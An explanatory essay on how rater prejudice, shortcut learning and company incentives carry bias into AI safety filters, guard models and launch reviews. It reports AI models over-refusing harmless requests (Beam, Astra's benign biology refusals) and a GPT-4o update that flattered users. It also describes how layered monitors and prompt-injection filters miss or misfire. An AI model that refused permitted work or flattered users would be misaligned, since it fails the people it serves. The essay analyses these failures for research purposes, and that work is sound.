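# How organisational and social biases propagate into AI safety filters and review processes

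## Safety filters, reviews and what it means for a bias to carry over

Companies that build AI systems use both software and human judgement to decide what those systems may say and which of them to release. A safety filter is any automated step that blocks, removes or flags content as harmful in training data, user requests or model outputs. Paid raters label content or compare a model's answers, moderators look at what the filters have flagged, and senior staff carry out a release review, the tests and decisions that determine whether a model or feature may launch.

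People write the rules for safety filters and reviews, and companies pay for the work, so social prejudices and company incentives could both shape the result. Two cases seem to show such influences. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. OpenAI had launched the update partly because users approved of it. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) found in *Not Safe for All* that filters on image generators misjudged some prompts written in non-standard dialects of English. Judging whether either case involves a bias that carried over from somewhere else requires knowing where the filtering happens and how researchers count a filter's mistakes.

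### One model, from training data to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its published documents cover most of the points where software or staff filtered or reviewed something. Beam, a downloadable model from Reflection AI, is a good model to study alongside it because its engineers described their safety training step by step.

The first filter is applied to the training data, before the model is trained. GPT-6 Astra's training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists keyword rules, trained classifiers and hash-matching among the means the company may use to exclude illegal material. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known files. Legislators therefore set some of the filtering criteria by defining what is illegal,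 and OpenAI sets the rest, since it also filters for "quality and safety". Software applies these criteria at OpenAI's expense.

Outside bodies write some of the lists that such filters use. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) describes an industry forum against terrorism whose shared database held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024. OpenAI uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation in its live products, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A mistake in a shared list can spread to every company that relies on it. A keyword rule that removes a harmless page from training data also disadvantages the page's author, who will probably never find out.

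Next the developer teaches the model which answers people prefer. In the usual method raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices, which then scores new answers while the main model trains. The company writes the raters' guidelines and pays them, directly or through a vendor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, in which training maximises a weighted sum:

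R = α × helpfulness + (1 − α) × safety

The weight α typically lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a refusal (the model declines to do what the user asked) scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while a full answer scores 0.9 and 0.3. With α at 0.7, the answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.37. With α at 0.4, the refusal does, 0.64 to 0.54. The helpfulness and safety scores reflect the raters' opinions, while α reflects the company's priorities. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell whether the scores or α changed.

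Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in which another AI model acted as the judge, failing responses that answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The training mix had five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged this model with one trained for general ability, which restored most of the lost compliance but reversed some of the increase in refusals. On the company's own test, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The five-to-one mix is one plausible reason for the shift towards refusal, but the report gives no results for a different mix.

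Before that stage, Reflection AI used a written policy to train Beam on when to refuse requests. It gave a model the policy and a request, and had it produce several answers with their reasoning. An AI judge discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused benign ones, and a second model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Beam then trained on these examples without seeing the policy, so it learned the policy writers' rules as two other models had interpreted them.

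OpenAI also trains Astra to follow its written policies, and it added a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Two people who send the same cybersecurity question can therefore get different answers, so how OpenAI assesses accounts matters as much as its policy on answers.

Guard models are language models trained to label requests or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and they operate once people use the system. On Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the response using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Running the fast check first reduces computation, but a harmful message that it misses may never reach the slower model. Qualified security researchers and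 life-science organisations can apply for a more permissive setting. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces its own guard model, lists censorship and overbroad filtering among the risks of running such a model under an inappropriate policy.

Human moderators see only a small part of the traffic. At OpenAI, trained staff assess accounts and conversations after automated systems have flagged them, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, and users who lose access can appeal, according to *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (OpenAI, 2026). Across the industry, human moderation is generally low-paid and distressing, and contract and gig workers do much of it, as Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) note in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. Software now does much of the work of applying the rules. The digital-rights group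 EFF wrote in July 2026 that automated moderation, which many platforms adopted in a hurry during the pandemic, had become permanent. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) describe a critical gap between platforms' written rules and how AI systems enforce them, so reading a policy is not enough to learn what a filter does.

The release review comes last. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, examines reports on a model's safeguards and dangerous capabilities, then recommends whether to deploy it. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outsiders when it judges that a launch warrants it. Four private firms red-teamed Astra, meaning they tried to make it fail in order to find its harms. Governments set some of the requirements,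 and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

So the people who write the release standard, apply it and decide on the launch all belong to the company that gains from launching, and they can also change the standard. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after finding that Astra might have reached its top danger level for cybersecurity. The timing is a reason to read the new text closely, but it does not show that the wish to launch shaped it, since the first model at that level would need new rules anyway.

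### Counting a filter's mistakes

Over-blocking means blocking acceptable content, and under-blocking means letting through content that breaks the policy. The false positive rate measures over-blocking as the share of acceptable items that the filter blocks. The true positive rate is the share of violating items that the filter catches, so one minus this rate measures under-blocking.

Most filters score content and block whatever reaches a fixed cut-off, called the decision threshold. One of the image filters that Kim and colleagues tested uses a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable content.

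In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev around a small language model and sent it 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The table gives their counts. "Stopped" covers every prompt that got no answer, including those the model itself refused.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts stopped (of 720) | Safe prompts stopped (of 250) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
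|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 193 | 3 | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Filter on requests | 703 | 27 | 97.6% | 10.8% |
| Filter on requests, with review of some answers | 680 | 10 | 94.4% | 4.0% |

The third set-up lets through 23 more harmful prompts than the second and wrongly refuses 17 fewer safe ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrongful refusal, which these counts don't measure. But a filter can sometimes be made safer without blocking more safe prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the third set-up's thresholds, fewer harmful prompts got answers and the refusal rate on safe ones stayed the same.

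Astra shows the same trade-off. The nonprofit SecureBio tested it with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. That is a big increase for a biologist with an ordinary question, but it isn't evidence of prejudice.

A disparity is the difference between two groups in a filter's error rate. Kim and colleagues subtract one group's rate from the other's. Proebsting and colleagues divide a group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, because a ratio makes gaps visible even when all the rates are low. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of one group's acceptable posts and 1% of acceptable posts overall, the difference is one percentage point, which sounds negligible, but the ratio is 2.

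### Why an unequal outcome is not enough

A filter can flag one group more often than another even when its error rates are the same for both, so comparing how often it flags each group is not enough to show bias. Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, with 100 violations in the first group and 20 in the second, and a filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable posts in both. It flags 135 posts from the first group and 67 from the second. The first group is flagged about twice as often because its base rate, the share of posts that break the policy, is higher.

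Proebsting and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at text the filter should have let through. They reason that text about a marginalised group may well include more hate speech aimed at it, so a raw count of flags would mix correct flags on hate speech with wrongful flags on other text.

That deals with base rates but not with differences in content. Acceptable posts from one group may look more like prohibited ones, for instance because more of them quote abuse the posters have received, and even a careful filter would make more mistakes on them. A policy can also affect some groups more than others. Astra's guard models restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment outside the trusted-access programme, which affects virologists much more than historians. Where OpenAI set that limit is debatable, but it is a defensible choice about risk and not evidence of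 hostility to virologists.

Equal measured error rates also don't prove that a filter is fair, because every error rate depends on somebody's decision about which items are acceptable. If the people who labelled the test data share a prejudice with the people who labelled the filter's training data, the filter will agree with the test and the audit will find nothing wrong.

### Social bias and organisational bias

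Social bias is prejudice towards a group, or unequal representation of it, within a population such as people who write web pages or a pool of raters. Organisational bias is a tendency to favour certain decisions because of an organisation's incentives, costs, hierarchy or legal exposure. It can occur even when no one involved is prejudiced.

The *Preparedness Framework* puts an incentive in writing: if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. One argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less once the danger is available elsewhere, but the clause still ties OpenAI's safety standard to its competitors' conduct.

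The effect of legal exposure is harder to interpret because it can push both ways. Penalties for illegal content encourage over-blocking, while the EU's Digital Services Act also requires providers to report on their automated tools and human moderators and lets users contest decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received no orders from member states under the act that year. Any pressure the act put on what OpenAI's services showed Europeans must therefore have come from its general rules, not from orders about particular content.

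The two kinds of bias can also combine. A company that saves money on moderators leaves more decisions to a classifier, and if the classifier's training labels reflect a social prejudice, that prejudice affects more decisions.

### Source, route and effect

A bias propagates when it passes from a source, by an identifiable route, into a filter's or reviewer's decisions. Showing propagation therefore requires establishing a source, a route and an effect. The source is a prejudice, a skewed sample or an incentive that exists upstream of the filter. The route is a particular step, such as labelling, the weight α or a leadership decision, through which the source could act. The effect is a difference between the actual decisions and those that the same filter or review would have produced without the bias.

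On this evidence, neither OpenAI's clause about rivals nor Astra's higher false positive rate in biology counts as propagation. In the first case, the source is competition and the route is the clause itself, but there is no effect unless the company uses the clause. In the second, the effect has been measured and the likely route is the stricter training and monitoring, but no one has identified a bias at the source.

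Few studies can establish all of this at once. Audits of finished filters, and comparisons of what a data filter removed with what it kept, can establish a disparity but usually don't show where it came from. Experiments with raters can establish a source by showing that people with different backgrounds or beliefs label the same text differently. To establish the route, researchers have to change one input, such as the labels or the written instructions, hold everything else fixed and see whether the filter's decisions change. This is the strongest design, though academics mostly have to run it on models much smaller than the commercial ones. Interviews, company records and outside examinations can document an incentive and the decision through which it worked, but they lack a comparison, because a company launches a given model only once and nobody can observe the same launch without the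 incentive.

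## Theories of how bias gets from an organisation or society into a filter

Two bodies of theory suggest possible routes for researchers to check when they trace how a bias reached a filter. Computer scientists explain how a filter picks up errors from its labels and training data. Sociologists explain why an organisation may keep a filter or a review process that works badly, even when its staff are honest and mean well. Most of the sociologists wrote about schools, hospitals and spacecraft, so applying their work to AI companies takes some care.

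### Labels that share the filter's errors

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 acceptable posts, and raters wrongly mark 5% of group A's and 15% of group B's as violations. A classifier that reproduces those labels exactly removes 50 posts from group A and 150 from group B, so its real false positive rates are 5% and 15%. But if an auditor tests it on labels from the same raters, all 200 removals count as correct, and the measured false positive rate is zero for both groups.

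A better filter would score worse on the same test. Suppose group B also writes 100 real violations, which the raters mark correctly. Engineers then improve the classifier so that it still catches all 100 but wrongly removes only 50 of the 150 mislabelled posts. It now removes 150 of the 250 posts that the raters labelled as violations, so its measured true positive rate falls from 100% to 60%, and a company that used this test to choose between the two filters would choose the original, biased one.

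An example from image analysis shows how much the choice of labels can matter. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae on 76 images against two sets of labels. The outlines scored 0.897 out of 1 for overlap with experts' labels and 0.973 with labels produced by another model, which had trained on some of the same expert data.

Biased labels can also make a model appear to be getting fairer when it is getting less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted some of the labels in several image collections. In a collection of celebrity faces, raising the corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured with the corrupted labels, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. We can learn little about moderation from the sizes of these effects, but testing a model against labels that share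 its errors is a problem there too.

The example of groups A and B assumes that the classifier reproduces the raters' mistakes, which it will do only if they follow a pattern it can detect, such as a dialect spelling. When the mistakes instead fall at random within each group, the classifier can't distinguish the acceptable posts from group B that the raters got wrong from the rest. If it recognises the group's writing, it gives all of group B's acceptable posts a score of about 0.15 and group A's about 0.05. With a decision threshold of 0.5 it blocks none of these posts, and the raters' bias has no effect. With a threshold of 0.1 it blocks every acceptable post from group B and none from group A. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, but the example shows that the effect of biased labels depends heavily on the threshold the company picks.

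Group-dependent label noise is labelling error whose rate differs between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) includes a small example in which training on such labels makes a classifier look fair when it isn't. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers flipped some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and trained classifiers on the result. Even a weak label bias had a sizable effect on fairness, and label bias did more damage than having too few examples from the group. Collecting more posts from group B, a common remedy, will therefore not help much if the same raters label them.

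### Shortcuts and feedback loops

A filter can also learn a disparity from training data in which every label is correct. Suppose 100 training posts mention a certain religion, and 80 of them are abusive. A classifier that treats the religion's name as a sign of abuse is right about those 80 posts and wrongly blocks the other 20. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a surface feature that happened to correlate with the label in its training data.

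*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) collects results on filters against prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI agent. A single word fragment associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. The filters rejected harmless reasoning up to 90% of the time when it came late in a text. Two filters learned different shortcuts, and both had their true positive rates fall by 45 to 56 percentage points.

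The paper concludes that better training on text can't solve the problem, because an instruction's danger depends on who gave it and with what authority, which the words don't show. This conclusion seems too strong for hate speech, where the rest of the sentence often shows whether a religion's name is part of an insult. Training on more varied examples could therefore make a filter rely less on the name alone.

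Shortcuts or biased labels could explain why the image filters that Kim and colleagues tested misjudged some prompts in non-standard dialects, and each cause would require a different fix.

Feedback loops arise when a new model trains on an old model's decisions. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) describes the problem of selective labels, in which nobody finds out whether a negative decision was right. If those decisions were biased, later models can have larger disparities. Suppose a moderation filter wrongly blocks 150 of group B's posts and nobody reviews them. If engineers count those posts as violations in the next training set, the new filter learns the old one's mistakes. If they leave the posts out, the new filter sees fewer acceptable examples of the kind it tends to misjudge. Having people review a random sample of blocked posts would break the loop. Appeals help less because many people never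 appeal.

### Several filters and repeated tests

A post often has to pass more than one filter. Suppose there are three, each wrongly flags 5% of group A's acceptable posts and 10% of group B's, and a single flag is enough to block a post. If the filters err independently, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of group A's acceptable posts and 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of group B's.

| Arrangement | Group A blocked | Group B blocked | Difference (points) | Ratio |
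|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Three independent filters, one flag blocks | 14.3% | 27.1% | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Three filters with identical errors, one flag blocks | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Three independent filters, all must flag | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 8 |

Adding filters more than doubles the difference between the groups but slightly lowers the ratio. Requiring all three filters to agree almost eliminates the difference and quadruples the ratio. Someone could therefore make either design look fair by choosing the measure. OpenAI's check on Astra's biology answers is closer to the last row, since the slower model looks only at what the fast classifier flags.

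*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for harmless requests and warns that the independence assumption behind stacked filters fails in practice. Filters built from one family of models tend to be fooled by the same input. Filters that can't read a language, such as Telugu written in another script in the book's example, also fail together. If the errors are identical, the second and third filters block nothing extra, so total over-blocking is lower than it would be with independent errors. But the filters block the same people every time, and the extra ones don't work as a check on the first.

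The correlation between filters' errors can also differ between groups. If the three filters err independently on group A's posts and identically on group B's, together they wrongly block 14.3% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's. This reverses the disparity, even though each filter alone is harsher on group B. Testing filters one at a time therefore can't establish how the whole system treats each group.

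The same problem arises in a release review when a team repeats tests. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, in three independent tries and 89.3% in ten. A team that retests after every failure and launches after the first pass will let many faulty models through, even if it runs each test honestly. A deadline is enough to cause this, because it gives the team a reason to repeat only the tests that failed.

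If the tries use similar questions on a similar model, their results are correlated and the chance stays closer to 20%. Retesting after a real repair is different because the model is no longer as faulty. An outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the company repaired the model or only retested it, so it would help if companies published the number of attempts.

### Ceremony and decoupling

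The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations have so many offices and procedures that do little for their work because society comes to regard certain structures as marks of a properly run organisation. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work, and an organisation without them can be accused of negligence. For example, an organisation needs No Smoking signs to avoid such accusations, "regardless of their enforcement".

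Following these structures strictly can interfere with the work, and checking their results can show that they achieve little. So organisations decouple, meaning that they keep the formal structure, let practice vary, and avoid inspecting the outcome. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals, for example, treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Instead of inspecting, organisations rely on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent, and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best.

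The theory applies best where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Users notice at once when a chatbot refuses a reasonable request, but nobody can readily count the harms that a safety filter prevented. If Meyer and Rowan are right, ceremony should be more common in the checks against under-blocking than in the parts of the system that users complain about.

Meyer and Rowan described a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a second gap, between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential. A company that promises human review of appeals but doesn't provide it has the first gap. If it reviews every appeal but uses reviewers who share the filter's mistakes, it has the second, and a compliance inspection would find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with the second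 gap to develop ever more complex structures, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed practitioners about red teaming and applied both ideas to it.

Closing the gap between policy and practice may widen the gap between practice and the policy's goal. Wijen, who studied sustainability standards, argued that in fields where causes and effects are hard to see, the rigid rules that secure compliance leave too little room for judgement about the goal. For example, a company might give its raters a strict list of banned words. The raters would then follow the policy, but they would also have to flag a post in which someone uses a slur about themselves.

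### How warning signs become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. The contractor's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission reported that NASA managers under schedule pressure had violated rules.

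The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case as an example of misconduct, but in *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she gave up that idea. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's documents and found that the managers had followed the rules. A "waiver", for instance, sounded to the commission like ignoring a safety constraint, but at NASA it was a signed document that granted an exception after an extra review.

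Vaughan's alternative was the normalisation of deviance. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, which became a precedent once the next flight returned safely. Over the years NASA accepted more and more damage. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced the earlier analyses.

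The evidence at the time was also confusing. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, some of the damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur, and eventually damage was so frequent that it looked routine.

Cost influenced which faults got attention. A NASA manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings because a booster whose parachute failed sank, and losing it was expensive. An AI company could easily set similar priorities. A harmful answer that makes the news hurts the company a good deal, while wrongful blocks among a small group of users hurt it little, so staff may note the wrongful blocks, judge them tolerable and leave the problem in the next version.

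In *System Effects*, Vaughan also uses structural secrecy to explain why NASA's many safety reviewers didn't intervene. Structural secrecy means that an organisation's structure and its dependence on other people's information obscure how serious a problem is. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers relied on the project team's analysis, and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for funding and couldn't run independent tests. An outside panel was independent but visited infrequently.

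Averages can also hide a filter's disparities. If a filter blocks 2% of acceptable posts from nine-tenths of its users and 10% from the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 2.8%. A manager who sees only that figure has no reason to check whether some users are blocked more often than others.

### Applying Vaughan to AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same kind of drift. They took four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure and illustrated them with three disasters.

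*Challenger* illustrates two of the mechanisms. One is production pressure. A launch schedule that had already slipped several times gradually reversed the burden of proof, so people urging caution had to show that a flight was unsafe. The other is false assurance from prior success, since each uneventful flight made the next approval easier.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is an example of structural secrecy, because the relevant information existed in the plant but never reached the people who could have acted on it. Operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings, and their training had not covered that combination of faults.

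The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is drawn from the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. During development, Boeing had given the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

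Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI development at once. Companies race each other, and they treat good benchmark scores and uneventful launches as evidence of safety. Safety teams and company leaders work with different information. Companies also define, carry out and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to constrain their own launches. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to Boeing's self-certification.

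This last comparison is the best supported, because companies' published policies show who applies the standard. OpenAI's framework fits the description. The claim about production pressure has weaker support. As evidence that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, the paper cites general works on competition in AI, including a 2016 theoretical model and a 2014 book, but it doesn't examine particular launch decisions. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure.

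### What would count against each theory

Few of these theorists made predictions about AI filters, so most entries in the table are extrapolations from their arguments.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Relabelling by different raters changes the filter's disparity | The disparity stays the same after relabelling and retraining |
| Shortcut learning | Changing one surface feature, such as a group's name, changes the decision | Decisions stay the same when only that feature changes |
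| Feedback loops | The disparity grows as the filter retrains on its own decisions | The disparity stays level or shrinks without outside correction |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Companies adopt the safety structures that outsiders expect and avoid measuring results | Companies measure results, publish failures and change course because of them |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff follow the procedure and the harm doesn't fall | The harm falls as compliance rises |
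| Normalisation of deviance | After uneventful launches, reviewers accept larger warning signs | Limits stay put or tighten after uneventful launches |
| Structural secrecy | Details of a fault drop out on the way to those who decide | Leaders see what the testers saw and approve anyway |

Outsiders can test some of the statistical predictions by experiment, but testing the organisational ones mostly requires a company's internal records. Measuring outcomes matters most for means–ends decoupling. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges corporate responsibility researchers to study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

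The contrary evidence in the last row, that leaders knew all the details and approved the launch anyway, would support a different theory, the "amoral calculator" model. In that model, managers weigh the gains from breaking a safety norm against the losses. Vaughan rejected it for *Challenger*, but it could still be true of another decision.

### Are the organisational theories fitted in hindsight?

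An investigator who already knows that O-rings destroyed *Challenger* will look for O-ring memos and see in them a gradual decline towards disaster. Nobody holds an inquiry into anomalies that engineers accepted and that never hurt anyone. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence exists only after the failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered. But the review collected studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it can't show how many organisations with the same dynamics never had an accident.

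In the last paragraph of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident because the organisational causes of the first were still present, as she points out in *NASA Revisited* (2006). In 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle *Columbia* at launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. NASA had accepted foam strikes on earlier flights much as it had accepted O-ring damage. The prediction was a modest success, since she gave no date and an experimental vehicle might well have failed again for other reasons.

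The investigation of *Columbia* produced better evidence. Investigators looked at other technical problems from the same period and organisational conditions for which NASA had halted launches and made repairs. Vaughan gives the example of a cracked fuel duct, which was an obvious threat to the shuttle. So schedule pressure and hierarchy don't always lead to normalisation, and the ambiguity of the warning sign matters too. By the time she testified to the investigators, Vaughan had found no sign that production pressure directly affected the decisions about *Columbia*, though it had affected those about *Challenger*. Normalisation may therefore not need all four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues list.

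Vaughan (2024) notes in her biography that she later studied air traffic control as a "negative case", an organisation that mostly gets things right. Comparing such organisations with ones that failed does more to answer the objection than studying another disaster would.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that can be run before a disaster happens. Researchers would collect successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and compare the dates and direction of the changes with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched.

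OpenAI's clause about rivals is a provision of that kind, while OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026 after new information emerged about Astra's abilities. Two cases can't settle the matter. The test also has a weakness, because a rival's launch is often both a competitive event and a source of safety information. Researchers would need to examine what each revision changed as well as when it came.

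### Incentives that push both ways

The theory that incentives bias filters predicts that fear of liability makes a company block too much and that pressure to launch makes it block too little. It doesn't explain either result if an analyst can pick whichever incentive fits.

A simple model shows how to make the claim testable. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the policy, M the cost to the company of letting a violation through, and W the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable item. Letting the item through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)W. The company therefore does best by blocking whenever

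p > W / (M + W)

If a missed violation and a wrongful block are equally bad for the company, the threshold is 0.5. If the risk of lawsuits makes a missed violation nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. In the earlier example with random labelling mistakes, this change takes the filter from blocking none of group B's acceptable posts to blocking all of them. The raters' prejudice and the company's fear of lawsuits both contribute to these wrongful blocks.

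Under this model, a company can also be strict on some topics and lax on others. Missing a dangerous biology question could have extremely serious consequences, so a rise in wrongful refusals on that topic makes sense. Flattering answers carry little legal risk and please users, whose approval counted in favour of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

The direction is still hard to predict in some cases. Meyer and Rowan's example of No Smoking signs suggests that if courts ask only whether a company had a filter, companies facing liability will build a visible filter but not necessarily a strict one. Pressure to launch can cause over-blocking too, because a crude list of banned words takes less time to build than a classifier that considers context. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that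 firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons.

A fair test would therefore state in advance which way filters should shift, and change one cost at a time. Suppose a new law raises the penalty for missing one kind of content. If liability drives over-blocking, filters should become stricter on that content but not on other subjects, and the change should be larger at companies the law covers. If filters tighten equally on all subjects, or at all companies, the law is probably not the cause.

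## Experiments with human raters and the models trained on their judgements

To test the theory of biased labels, researchers can hire raters, change what they see and train a classifier on the results. An influential early test concerned African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity scorer made by Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, though AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

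### From dialect to label to classifier

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used software to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE). That probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so the raters mostly seem to have found AAE rude rather than hateful.

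The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

The raters had not called those AAE tweets offensive, so the classifier can't have copied its mistakes from individual labels. It probably learned to treat the dialect as a sign of offensiveness. Its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Given its high false positive rate on AAE tweets, that is possible only if raters had marked at least 88% of the AAE test tweets as offensive. The sampling may partly explain this high share, since the people who built the collection started from a database of hate speech terms.

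Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race. The first classifier marked 20.0% of Black authors' tweets as offensive and 13.5% of white authors' tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the gap is in flagging rates, not error rates. Interpreting it as bias requires assuming, as the researchers explicitly do, that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects.

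Finally, they tested whether prompting raters to consider dialect or race changed their ratings. New crowd workers labelled 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third read instructions to consider the author's likely race. Raters judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

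The groups differed only in the information they were given, so this is good evidence that raters' unfamiliarity with a dialect affects their labels. It doesn't establish that the new labels were more accurate. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge, and three-quarters of the workers were white. Sap and colleagues didn't retrain a classifier on the new labels or on data balanced by dialect, so the experiment doesn't show how either change would affect a filter.

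### Raters' beliefs and politics

In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts and less than 1% for AAE posts. In this study, raters' prejudice therefore explains the under-blocking of racist posts much better than the over-blocking of AAE.

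A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary labelling work. There, conservative raters did find AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. But raters' race didn't predict their ratings of AAE posts in either study. This surprised the researchers and suggests that hiring more Black raters would not by itself remove the dialect bias.

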